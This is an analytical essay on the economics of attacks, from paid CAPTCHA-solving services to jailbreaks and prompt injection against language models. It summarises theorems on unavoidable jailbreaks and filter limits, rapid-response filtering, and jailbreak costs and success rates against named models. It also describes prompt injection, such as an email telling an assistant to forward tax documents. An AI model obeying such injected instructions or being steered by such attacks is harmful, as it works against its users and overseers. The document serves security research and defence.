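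Making an existing puzzle harder can burden people while barely hindering solving services. hCaptcha lets websites choose a difficulty level, but Jin and colleagues found that the choice made little difference to the services. Searles and colleagues found that the difficult setting raised people's average solving time from about 19 seconds to 32 and lowered their accuracy from 81% to 71%.

Multimodal models, which take pictures and written instructions together, have since made new kinds of object less effective as protection. An attacker can give such a model the puzzle's own instructions without training anything. Browser agents, which use these models to click and type on web pages, can also attempt puzzles that require dragging or turning something. A new design therefore has to defeat models with no CAPTCHA training. A provider that claims its design does this should publish success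 rates for people and current models on the same puzzles, and repeat the comparison whenever a better model comes out.

### Paying people to answer

Attackers could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, so they never had to wait for better software. Motoyama and colleagues studied this market from both sides. As customers, they sent eight solving services a puzzle every five minutes for up to about four months, using images from 25 popular websites and reCAPTCHA. They treated the most common answer to each image as correct. When they checked about a thousand images by hand, that answer was wrong for just over 8%.

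Two of the services closed during the study, possibly because cheaper competitors undercut them. The other six performed as follows.

| Service | Price per 1,000 answers | Median seconds | Wrong answers | Answers per second at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigate | $1.00 | 9.6 | 12.4% | 27–41 or more |
| CaptchaBot | $1.00 | 12.8 | 13.3% | 14–15 |
| DeCaptcher | $2.00 | 17.1 | 10.3% | 14–15 |
| BeatCaptchas | $6.00 | 17.3 | 10.3% | 8 |
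| BypassCaptcha | $6.50 | 14.1 | 19.9% | 4 |
| ImageToText | $20.00 | 9.4 | 11.3% | not measured |

The price of a CAPTCHA-solving service was a poor guide to its quality. Antigate was almost as fast as a service that charged twenty times as much, although Motoyama and colleagues had to offer it $2 to get priority when it was busy. BeatCaptchas appeared to be passing its customers' puzzles to DeCaptcher and charging three times the price. Some expensive services survived because they were built into popular spamming tools, until other programmers wrote add-ons that connected those tools to cheaper services.

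The most expensive service, ImageToText, did stand out when the puzzle was unfamiliar. Motoyama and colleagues made their own version of Asirra, a CAPTCHA that asks visitors to find the cats among twelve pictures of cats and dogs. ImageToText's workers solved 39.9% of these over twelve days and improved over that time, while most of the other services solved less than 7%. DeCaptcher began selling Asirra answers for $4 per thousand five weeks after Microsoft first used the test on one of its sites. A new kind of puzzle delayed the human services too, but only by about the time it took to instruct the workers.

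To see the market from the workers' side, Motoyama and colleagues signed up to solve CAPTCHAs for the sites that supplied Antigate and DeCaptcher. They sent each puzzle they received back to the same service as paying customers and submitted the answer they got, so that the people who would have solved it without the study still did.

The sites paid between 50 cents and $1 per thousand answers. At 75 cents, a worker who needs 10 to 13 seconds for each puzzle earns 21 to 27 cents an hour. The rate had been as high as $10 per thousand in 2007. It fell because anyone with an internet connection could do the work, and employers kept moving to countries with lower wages. One site published the earnings of its top 100 workers, whose average monthly pay fell from $106 to $47 between December 2009 and January 2010. Motoyama and colleagues also sent out images in which they asked for the current time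 in various languages. Of the 1,583 usable replies, 78% gave the time in the zone that includes China.

### When a tenth of a cent is enough

At $1 per thousand, a correct answer cost a tenth of a cent, and the services did not charge for wrong ones. A CAPTCHA therefore adds a tenth of a cent to *c* in the break-even condition, which deters anyone whose attempts earn less than $1 per thousand.

A CAPTCHA can make guessing passwords unprofitable. If one guess in a million opens an account worth $10, a thousand guesses earn one cent on average, and no attacker will pay $1 to get the CAPTCHAs solved. Someone reselling concert tickets at a profit of $50 each will pay, because the cost of solving a CAPTCHA is tiny compared with the profit.

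Email accounts fall in between, because their value depends on how long the provider leaves them open. A pharmacy spammer earned a commission of about $4 per million messages, so he had to send about 250 messages from an account to recover the tenth of a cent he paid to have the CAPTCHA solved. Motoyama and colleagues estimated about 100, because they counted the whole sale price instead of the commission and rounded the revenue up. They warned that their estimate was rough, partly because spam from a reputable email service is more likely to arrive and so is worth more.

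A CAPTCHA deters spammers if the provider closes each account after 50 messages, but it is a trivial expense if the provider allows 10,000. CAPTCHAs and account closures therefore work best together. Motoyama and colleagues argued that a website should rely on the CAPTCHA alone until an attacker would break even, and only then use checks that cost more or annoy users more, such as sending a code by text message. Google was already doing something similar when it saw several registrations from one address. Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per thousand on the black market, became hard to find at any price.

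Prices changed little afterwards. More than a decade later, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues found in *C-FRAME* that services were charging about $1 to $4 per thousand to solve much more elaborate CAPTCHAs. They also found a way to see which websites customers were attacking. Modern CAPTCHAs work only if the solver's browser appears to be on the website under attack, so the services now have to give their workers its address.

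Nguyen and colleagues ran four worker accounts at two CAPTCHA-solving services for 92 days in 2023. To avoid helping with any attack, they used software that altered the code identifying the website, so each puzzle failed to load. They recorded 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 sites.

About 60% of the requests were for Twitter, mostly to open accounts in bulk. Others came from ticket resellers, and their timing matched when tickets for Taylor Swift's concerts in Brazil and Coldplay's in Europe went on sale. Drivers for Amazon's delivery service used bots to claim shifts before their colleagues could. Some people wanted appointments for visas or British driving tests, and others were downloading public records from government websites, which may not have been malicious.

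These are requests rather than successful attacks, and two services cannot represent the whole market. Twitter used Arkose's puzzles, so its share of the requests also explains why 84% were for those puzzles. But the collection still lists activities that are worth more than a fraction of a cent per attempt, so the cost of solving a CAPTCHA is not enough on its own to deter them.

### What the puzzles cost everyone else

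Searles and colleagues paid 1,400 people to solve ten CAPTCHAs each. Half of the 1,000 participants in the main experiment knew that the task was to solve CAPTCHAs. The others thought they were testing account-creation forms, and had to solve a CAPTCHA each time they submitted one. They took about 27% longer on average, which suggests that earlier studies underestimated the burden on users by asking participants only to solve CAPTCHAs. Older participants were also slower, by about 0.09 seconds for each year of age.

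In a follow-up with 574 people, 174 (30%) gave up before the end. People filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. These figures don't reliably predict how many customers a website would lose, because there was no comparison group doing the same task without CAPTCHAs, the form-filling version was longer, and someone who abandons ten forms for a small payment might still finish one form for something she wants.

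If a visitor values her time at $15 an hour, a CAPTCHA that takes 20 seconds costs her about 8 cents. An attacker can buy the answer for 0.2 cents, about a fortieth as much. Showing CAPTCHAs to every visitor therefore costs legitimate users much more in total than it costs attackers, unless attackers greatly outnumber them.

### Scores, devices and histories

CAPTCHA providers responded by showing fewer puzzles and monitoring how visitors behave. The website includes a program from the provider that records data such as mouse movements and browser details. The provider uses this data to estimate the risk that the visitor is a bot, and gives the browser a token. The website's server then sends the token to the provider and receives the result directly, so the visitor can't tamper with it. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, introduced in 2018, never shows a puzzle. It returns a score, and the website decides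 the lowest score it will accept.

CAPTCHAs that score a user's reputation use evidence much as spam filters use a sender's record, and attackers have found similar ways around them. Nguyen and colleagues describe how customers of solving services can now lend the worker their internet connection, cookies and browser details, so that the person who earns the token looks like the bot that will use it. Some services encourage workers to build up a normal-looking history on their Google accounts to improve their scores. Jin and colleagues found that answers from workers with higher scores cost more. Even so, attackers could rent a good reputation for at most about $3 per thousand answers.

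Risk scoring also abandons part of the original idea behind CAPTCHAs. Von Ahn and colleagues did not allow a CAPTCHA to depend on secret code or data, but a risk score is easier to fake if the attacker knows what goes into it. Defeating a risk score also need not advance artificial intelligence, since an attacker may only have to copy somebody's cookies. Users give up privacy instead of time, because the provider can observe them on every site that uses its program. People who block tracking or share an internet address with many strangers look suspicious, and may face more puzzles or be locked out.

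Device attestation checks a visitor's device instead of their behaviour. A phone or computer contains a secret key in its hardware, and uses it to sign a statement that the device is genuine and its software unmodified. The website can accept this statement instead of a solved puzzle. An attacker then needs real devices, although the statement does not show that a person is present. If a phone costs $50 and the website accepts only five new accounts from each one, the phone adds $10 to the cost of an account. If the attacker can use the same phone for 100,000 accounts, it adds only a twentieth of a cent to each, which is less than he would have paid for a CAPTCHA.

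The limit on each device therefore matters more than the attestation, but to enforce it, somebody must count each device's attestations. An intermediary can do this and hide the device's identity from the website, though users then have to trust the intermediary. People with old phones, unusual operating systems or software they have modified may fail the check, and device makers gain some control over who can use the web.

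A website can also consider an account's age and past activity. A ten-year-old account with ordinary activity is harder to produce in bulk than a correct CAPTCHA answer, although criminals can steal old accounts or let new ones age before using them. Newcomers have no history, so they face most of the checks, and a site that wants new members can't make those checks very demanding.

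## Can the supply of jailbreaks run out?

Spammers, malware authors and CAPTCHA solvers kept finding attacks that worked, but that history does not prove their success was inevitable. For language models, two groups have published theorems which imply, under certain assumptions, that a developer cannot get rid of every jailbreak. A third group has shown that a filter can learn from a single example to block most jailbreaks of the same class. These findings are compatible because even a few classes can contain endless variants.

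### A small chance of bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved the earlier of the two results. They give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad behaviour) and +1 (very good), and measure a model's behaviour by the average score of the sentences it writes. They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

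*P* = α × *P*₋ + (1 − α) × *P*₊

Here *P*₋ is the badly behaved source, *P*₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of *P*₋ before any prompt. The idea is that a model learns from all sorts of writers, and that safety training makes the bad ones rarer in its output but doesn't remove them.

The theorem assumes that α is greater than zero and that the bad source stays bad after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. It also assumes that the two sources remain easy to tell apart. Whenever the bad source writes another sentence, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two sources give it must average more than β. Then, for any small number ε, some prompt pulls the model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs only about

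(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences to do so.

The reasoning resembles that of a naive Bayes spam filter. A prompt is evidence about which source is writing, and each sentence that fits the bad source better raises the odds that the bad source is writing. Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 10, so that a typical sentence of this kind multiplies the odds by about 22,000. After one sentence, the odds are still about 45,000 to 1 against the bad source. After two, they are about 2 to 1 against, and after three, they are more than 10,000 to 1 in favour.

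Making bad behaviour rarer therefore achieves little by itself. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences for this model, and would give 4.5 if the developer made bad behaviour another billion times less likely. Wolf and colleagues also considered a model that writes several answers and shows only the best-behaved one, but choosing from a hundred answers adds less than half a sentence at the same β.

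The researchers could not extract the bad source from a real model, so as a stand-in they retrained a copy of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, to behave badly. A few sentences written by the copy made the original behave badly too, and the number needed was roughly what their fitted formula predicted. Anyone who could retrain the model could therefore find such prompts easily, at least for the traits tested, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. An attacker facing a hosted model does not have its parameters, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long the search would take.

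The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the bad source stays bad after every prompt. A language model gives almost any sentence some tiny probability, but the theorem needs a coherent source of bad text, and Wolf and colleagues left open how well real models can be divided into such sources. For dangerous requests, the source would also have to produce correct answers. If the developer had kept the relevant facts out of the training data, the source might comply with a request without giving the information needed.

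### When the filter is weaker than the model

Wolf and colleagues' theorem is about a model on its own, but many providers also screen prompts with a safeguard classifier. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and five co-authors asked whether such a filter could make an unsafe model safe. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, give their main theorem. Take any source of innocent prompts, as long as it is varied enough. Then there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that:

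- the harmful prompts make the model give harmful answers, and
- no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that can be set quickly but take a chosen amount of computation to solve, and using many computers at once doesn't speed up the solution. Cryptographers have proposed several such puzzles, each of which works only if some problem is as hard as it appears. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals when it screens a prompt.

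If a filter can't tell two kinds of prompt apart, it must block nearly the same share of each. A filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts would stop only about 1% of the harmful ones, and a filter that stops 90% of harmful prompts would also block about 90% of the innocent ones. The result is stronger than Cohen's theorem about viruses in one respect, because one model and one source of prompts defeat every fast filter, whereas Cohen's attacker builds a new program for each detector.

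But the theorem proves only that such a model exists. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way. They had to give it a special mode for recovering and obeying hidden instructions, though any user can trigger that mode without colluding with the model's developer. They argue that one such model is enough, because a regulator or company that imposes a filter from outside, without access to the model's parameters, needs it to work on every model. This is a good argument against claims that a filter can make any model safe, but a weaker one against a filter that a provider builds for its own model and tests with that model.

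Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes further than the theorem when it says that the results should hold for any filter-based system. Real models may well have exploitable gaps of this kind, and the article describes another group of researchers who used a related method to get past the filters of several commercial systems. But their result is evidence about those filters, and the proof does not extend it to every other filter.

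The assumption about speed is realistic for many systems. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, a widely available filter, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models it might protect. Providers keep filters small because users dislike waiting and because screening every prompt costs money. A filter that used as much computation as the model would roughly double the cost of each answer.

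Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. The same filters then checked the answers of models that other developers had altered to comply with harmful requests. Of the prompts, 20 to 23% got past Llama Guard 2 at both stages, compared with 66 to 71% for ShieldGemma. When the researchers disguised the prompts, 66 to 88% got past Llama Guard 2's prompt check. Both filters were weak, but these results do not test the theorem, because the disguises were simple ones that a filter could learn to recognise.

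### What the theorems leave open

A provider can also check the model's answers. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail too, even if the filter does more computation than the model. But their theorem assumes that harm can be measured only in the outside world, and that neither the model nor the filter has access to that measure. Their example is a business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain clients. They accept that if harmful answers are easy to recognise, a filter for them is easy to build. Instructions for making a known weapon are easier to recognise as harmful than the business plan is, provided the filter can read the answer in the form the model writes it.

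A filter may also rewrite a prompt instead of accepting or rejecting it. Ball and colleagues show that some harmful prompts survive this, but their theorem covers only edits that a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as a model's output) could survive. No known watermark survives every possible edit, so the theorem does not cover thorough rewriting.

The theorems apply less to defences placed elsewhere. Wolf and colleagues considered models whose parameters stay fixed, and left out methods that steer a model's internal activity as it writes. Ball and colleagues studied filters that can't see this activity, and they favour giving auditors access to the model's internals. A provider can also review conversations afterwards. If it uses an hour of computation to review a suspicious conversation that took the model a minute, the main theorem's assumption that the filter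 has less computing power than the model no longer holds. The review comes too late to withhold the answer, but the provider can close the account and retrain the filter before the next attempt.

Neither theorem measures how many attempts an attacker needs, what they cost or how many other people will find the same attack, and neither shows that there are many attack classes. The prompts that Wolf and colleagues' theorem guarantees all work by making the bad source more likely than the good one. They might therefore all belong to a single class, which a separate filter could learn to recognise even though the model could not resist it by itself.

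### Blocking a class from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a class of jailbreaks a filter can learn to block from a few examples. Attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release, so the researchers studied how quickly a provider could recover from a break rather than how to build an unbreakable defence.

Peng and colleagues used six known jailbreaking strategies against three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each strategy, they gave the defence one successful jailbreak. A language model then wrote imitations of it for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers trained the filter on these imitations and on harmless queries, then tested it on new jailbreaks. Some used the original strategy, and others used a modified version that was not in the training data.

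The filter was Llama Guard 2, which had let through a third of the known jailbreaks in Ball and colleagues' tests. After retraining, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for familiar versions and 93.6% for modified ones. One of the six strategies disguised the wording of requests, much as Ball and colleagues did, so even a small filter's weakness to one kind of disguise need not be permanent.

When Peng and colleagues trained on the original examples alone, attacks of both kinds together succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when they added 1,000 attempts at imitation per strategy. Using a more capable model to write the imitations helped less. The success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest.

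Another defence worked more like antivirus signatures. A language model wrote text patterns that matched the observed jailbreaks and their imitations, and a filter blocked any prompt that matched one. With one example per strategy, this cut the success rate of familiar versions more than 15-fold, but it was much less effective than the retrained filter against modified versions. The retrained filter, which was the best defence, learned something the variants had in common, while the patterns depended more on the variants' exact form.

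A 15-fold reduction is large, but it may not stop a determined attacker. If one try in three used to work, about one in 47 would work afterwards. Someone who wanted a single dangerous answer might keep trying that long, but someone who needed thousands would find it much harder. The reduction matters more if the provider notices the first few failures and closes the account.

In these tests, as in Lowd and Meek's experiment with retrained spam filters, the attacker could not respond after the retraining. Peng and colleagues chose the modified versions themselves, and no attacker studied the retrained filter for weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works might design strategies to exploit it. The results also do not show how well training on six strategies protects against a seventh, because each modified attack was related to one the filter had seen.

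The false positive results were reassuring, but the test was easy. All the defences refused more harmless queries than before, though the retrained filter refused only slightly more. The queries came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that other software had already screened for inappropriate content, and the retrained filter had been trained on queries of the same kind. Queries from chemists or security researchers whose legitimate work looks dangerous would be a harder test.

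Rapid response also depends on the provider finding out about the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider could recognise harmful answers after sending them, even if not in time to stop them. They warned that this may be inadequate when one answer is enough to cause serious harm. A spam filter can safely learn from the first thousand copies of a new message because each copy does little damage, but a jailbreak that gets help with a weapon may lead to serious harm the first time it works.

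### Known attacks and known defences

A comparison of commercial models is more recent evidence that defenders can block whole classes of jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026), a non-profit research organisation, tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It broke known jailbreaks into basic parts and built software that recombined them automatically. It ran several hundred thousand prompts and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological or cyber attacks. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against Grok and Gemini and none against Claude and GPT.

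FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which a defence already exists. This is weak evidence that attackers are running out of new classes, because the method largely guaranteed the result. Software that recombines parts of known attacks will mostly find more attacks of known kinds, and would probably miss a class nobody had thought of. The hundreds of jailbreaks may also come from a small number of ideas, just as 41 decryption routines were behind more than a million attacks in the malware study.

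The same collection of parts produced hundreds of working attacks on two models and none on the other two, Claude and GPT, so developers can evidently block a wide range of recombinations without having seen each one. At least within the scope of FAR.AI's tests, the software it used had effectively run out of universal jailbreaks against Claude and GPT.

Even so, this is not clean evidence of depletion, because the developers had changed their systems as well as fixing reported flaws. FAR.AI attributes the stronger results to more than a year of investment in several layers of defence. It also held back some of its attacks, and says that an expert who learned from each result could probably find many more ways past the defences. For some models, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

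Developers can also lose progress, as the makers of spam filters and OpenBSD did. A developer who replaces a language model has to make sure the new one resists the old attacks. The new model may also have abilities the old one lacked, such as understanding pictures, that allow new attacks. The number of classes of jailbreak that work could then rise again, even if every earlier fix was sound.

### Those who expect no final fix

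Some of the clearest statements that no complete fix is coming are about prompt injection, a related attack. A jailbreak comes from the user, but in prompt injection someone else hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, and the user is usually the victim. For example, an assistant that summarises a user's email might obey a message telling it to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger.

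OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to scams aimed at people. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for its user. OpenAI trained a language model to attack this agent, and now uses the successful attacks to train new versions of the agent and improve the safeguards around it. This is rapid response in a working product, though OpenAI did not report how much it reduced successful attacks. OpenAI says it aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly, which does not require the supply of attacks to run out.

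The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a more fundamental argument in the same month, December 2025, in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The paper compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

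SQL injection came close to disappearing because defenders changed the design so that malicious inputs no longer worked, not because they collected every such input. David C argues that language models offer no such fix, because they process instructions and data as one stream of text and predict what comes next. He advises designers to limit what the system can do if an attack succeeds, for example by not letting a model that reads strangers' emails use powerful tools. He warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

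The programmer Simon Willison (2025) uses the same comparison to reject defences that work 99% of the time. SQL injection has a complete fix, so nobody would accept one that lets through one attack in a hundred. His standard makes sense for an agent with access to a bank account, because an attacker can send it a thousand messages for almost nothing and expect about ten to work. It is less persuasive as a reason to dismiss partial defences altogether, because when no complete fix is available, forcing attackers to make a hundred times as many attempts may still be very useful.

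These arguments apply only partly to jailbreaks. Separating instructions from data would not stop a jailbreak, because the attacker is the user, who is allowed to give instructions. The provider has to decide whether the request is acceptable. But some answers are unacceptable whoever asks for them, whereas forwarding a document may be harmful or may be what the user wants. A provider may therefore find a successful jailbreak easier to recognise than a successful prompt injection, even though it can't rely on the same design changes.

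Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are pessimistic about both in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They start with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers spent a decade trying to stop attackers from fooling these programs with changes too small for people to notice. The problem remains largely unsolved, even though it was unusually well defined, often with a fixed limit on how much each pixel could change and a clear test of whether the label was wrong.

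Jailbreaks lack even these advantages, because an attacker can type anything and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Rando and colleagues add that people were still better than automated methods at finding the strongest attacks, so defenders could not rely on a program to measure how weak a system was. They warn that another decade of research may produce no meaningful progress.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that developers have barely improved the worst case, which is what matters if one success is dangerous. They also address the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors in labelling pictures, because some answers are unacceptable in any context. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, including a series of answers that each look harmless.

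Their warning about slow progress dates from early 2025, and some of the evidence has changed since. OpenAI's automated attacker found methods that its human testers had not, and FAR.AI's tests show that at least two models can withstand a large automated search. But neither test establishes the worst case, so the main argument still holds. That argument is against expecting a guarantee, though, and a developer can make most attacks unprofitable without one.

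### How many have nobody found?

The overlap between the attacks that two independent searches find would help show how many remain undiscovered, as it does for software flaws, but there is little such evidence for jailbreaks. OpenAI says its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing campaign or in outside reports. This suggests that the human testers and outsiders had not found every strategy, but OpenAI did not say how many strategies were new or how many had been found by both the automated attacker and people. The automated attacker could also read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot, so it may have been exploring different kinds of attacks. These attacks were prompt injections, and the overlap may differ for jailbreaks.

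There is equally little evidence on how long a public jailbreak keeps working. According to Rando and colleagues, developers often patch their models as soon as someone reports a new attack, sometimes without announcing the change. But FAR.AI found that some of its working jailbreaks used parts that anyone could find on public forums and in code repositories in about fifteen minutes. A jailbreak can evidently be useless against one model and still work on another. Researchers therefore have to measure its lifetime separately for each system, and the longest lifetime is the one that matters to an attacker who can switch models.

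It is unclear whether anyone has made a capture-recapture estimate for jailbreaks. The arithmetic would be easy, but researchers would have to decide what counts as the same attack. Two people will almost never write exactly the same prompt, so researchers would have to compare classes of attack, and the estimate would depend heavily on how broadly they defined each class.

Suppose two teams test the same model and an analyst sorts their jailbreaks into broad classes. The first team found eight classes, the second found six, and four of these were found by both. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4, or 12, and the teams have found ten of them. A second analyst divides the same jailbreaks more finely and gets 30 classes for the first team and 24 for the second, again with four in common. The estimate is now 180, and the teams have found 50. The first analyst would conclude that the supply had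 nearly run out, while the second would conclude that the teams had found little more than a quarter of it.

The most useful way to define a class of jailbreaks is by what a fix blocks. If retraining a filter on one jailbreak also stops another, the two belong to the same class for the defender, however different they look. To apply this test, a provider could keep one version of its system unchanged and have two teams attack it independently. It would then retrain a separate copy of the filter on each jailbreak and check which others that copy stops. Outsiders can't do this with a hosted model, because they can't retrain its filter or be sure that the system hasn't changed between tests.

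## Has jailbreaking become more expensive?

Testers can measure how much time or money it takes to find a jailbreak, though nobody can yet count how many remain. On the best-defended models, the time has risen from minutes to hours for the requests that developers try hardest to block. Other leading models still cost less than $300 to break.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with AI companies to test their safeguards by posing as an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. On each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

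Part of this difference arises because the expert used an already public weakness against the earlier system, while the later system required a new jailbreak. The ten minutes therefore leave out the work of discovering that weakness. Criminals can use public weaknesses too, so the ratio is a fair guide to how much longer an attacker with the same skills would have needed. But it probably overstates how much harder it became to discover a jailbreak, and it comes from only two systems.

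If an expert's time costs $150 an hour, the cost of the search rose from $25 to about $1,050. That would deter someone who wanted a model to write insults, but hardly anyone serious about building a weapon. An attacker can also spread this cost over all the requests they make before the provider blocks the jailbreak.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Progress was also uneven. Some recent systems were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and a given system was often much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology. AISI suggests that a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to defend because a strict filter blocks fewer innocent users.

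More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. When AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance in a public attack competition, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies credits the gains to investment in engineering rather than to more intelligent models. Developers had added new layers of defence between the two tests, so the extra hours are poor evidence that jailbreaks are running out.

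OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also suggests that these layers matter more than the model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its full production safeguards, using difficult multi-message attacks, and Sol resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI calls these results directional rather than definitive, but they give no sign that the newer model was harder to jailbreak on its own.

OpenAI also says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. This does not mean that jailbreaks became ten times as expensive, because a filter can block more simply by being stricter, and OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards inconvenience legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

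### What FAR.AI's search cost

FAR.AI's comparison of commercial models expressed their resistance to jailbreaks in dollars (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million variants. They tested 1,500 of these. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500 from building blocks that usually work.

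The researchers wrote or adapted 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each variant on a few requests and ran the full set only on variants that did well. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it passed the 75% threshold in at least one domain. They used the models through the same kind of interface as paying customers.

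| Model | Found in 1,000 random attacks | Found in 500 expert attacks | Total | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |

The totals appear in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), but the costs apply only to the random search. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. If his attacks cost as much to test as random ones, his search would have cost about $5 per jailbreak on Grok and $11 on Gemini, plus his pay. An attacker interested in a single domain could also pay less than the headline price. In the cyber domain, a random search of Grok cost only $24 per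 jailbreak, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

The 448 jailbreaks are variants rather than separate weaknesses. If 6.3% of random combinations work on Grok, then over six million of the more than 100 million possible combinations should work. Timm and colleagues also compared the expert's attacks with the random ones across the two weaker models and five domains, and found that ranking the ten model-domain pairs by success rate gave almost the same order for both methods. They conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but didn't reveal new kinds of weak point.

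Unlike the other two figures, the $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because FAR.AI's search never succeeded. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 260 at the 95% confidence level. The bound therefore depends on how long FAR.AI searched as well as on how strong the safeguards are. If FAR.AI had tested twice as many attacks and none had worked, the bound would have roughly doubled. The real cost could be slightly above $14,000 or a thousand times higher.

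The scoring probably made the counts too low. Timm and colleagues compared their automated scorers with human judgements of 600 attempts. The scorers counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and miss the threshold. In biology the scorers missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked could appear to miss the threshold. The missed successes may cluster among vague answers, which would make the undercount smaller for the strongest jailbreaks.

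FAR.AI also tested three earlier models, which allows a limited comparison over time. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, he found at least as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3. The other two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, withstood every attack, so the test could not show whether their successors were stronger.

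### Why AISI succeeded where FAR.AI failed

AISI's published record covers models released up to October 2025, while FAR.AI tested models from 2026. But even if both had tested the same model, AISI could have broken it while FAR.AI failed to, because they measured different kinds of effort.

FAR.AI fixed each attack in advance. It left out all methods that adjust to a model's responses because they were too expensive to run on so many requests. Timm and colleagues say that such methods can work particularly well against strong models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said explicitly that FAR.AI's test was not the hardest possible. AISI's specialists, by contrast, could spend hours on one system and change their approach as they learned.

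AISI's testers may also have had easier access than a criminal would. AISI partners with developers, which may spare its testers some obstacles, such as having to open a new account whenever the provider closes one. Work that took experts seven hours could take an outsider much longer, and AISI expects that a novice would need far more time.

Tests by Cisco, which sells network and security products, suggest that persistence helps attackers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes the tests, which covered 15 hosted models and used about 30,000 single messages and more than 1,400 longer conversations. According to Cisco's *proprietary problems*, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with one message and 24.68% in a conversation. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.10% and 73.35%. For Claude models, they rose from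 low single figures to between 11% and 16%.

These increases do not translate directly into lower costs, because a conversation takes more messages than a single attempt. The two sets of attacks must also have differed in more than persistence. Attacks on one of Amazon's models succeeded almost 35 percentage points less often in conversations than in single attempts, and continuing a conversation can hardly undo an attack that has already worked. Cisco also counted individual successes, whereas AISI and FAR.AI looked for jailbreaks that an attacker could reuse.

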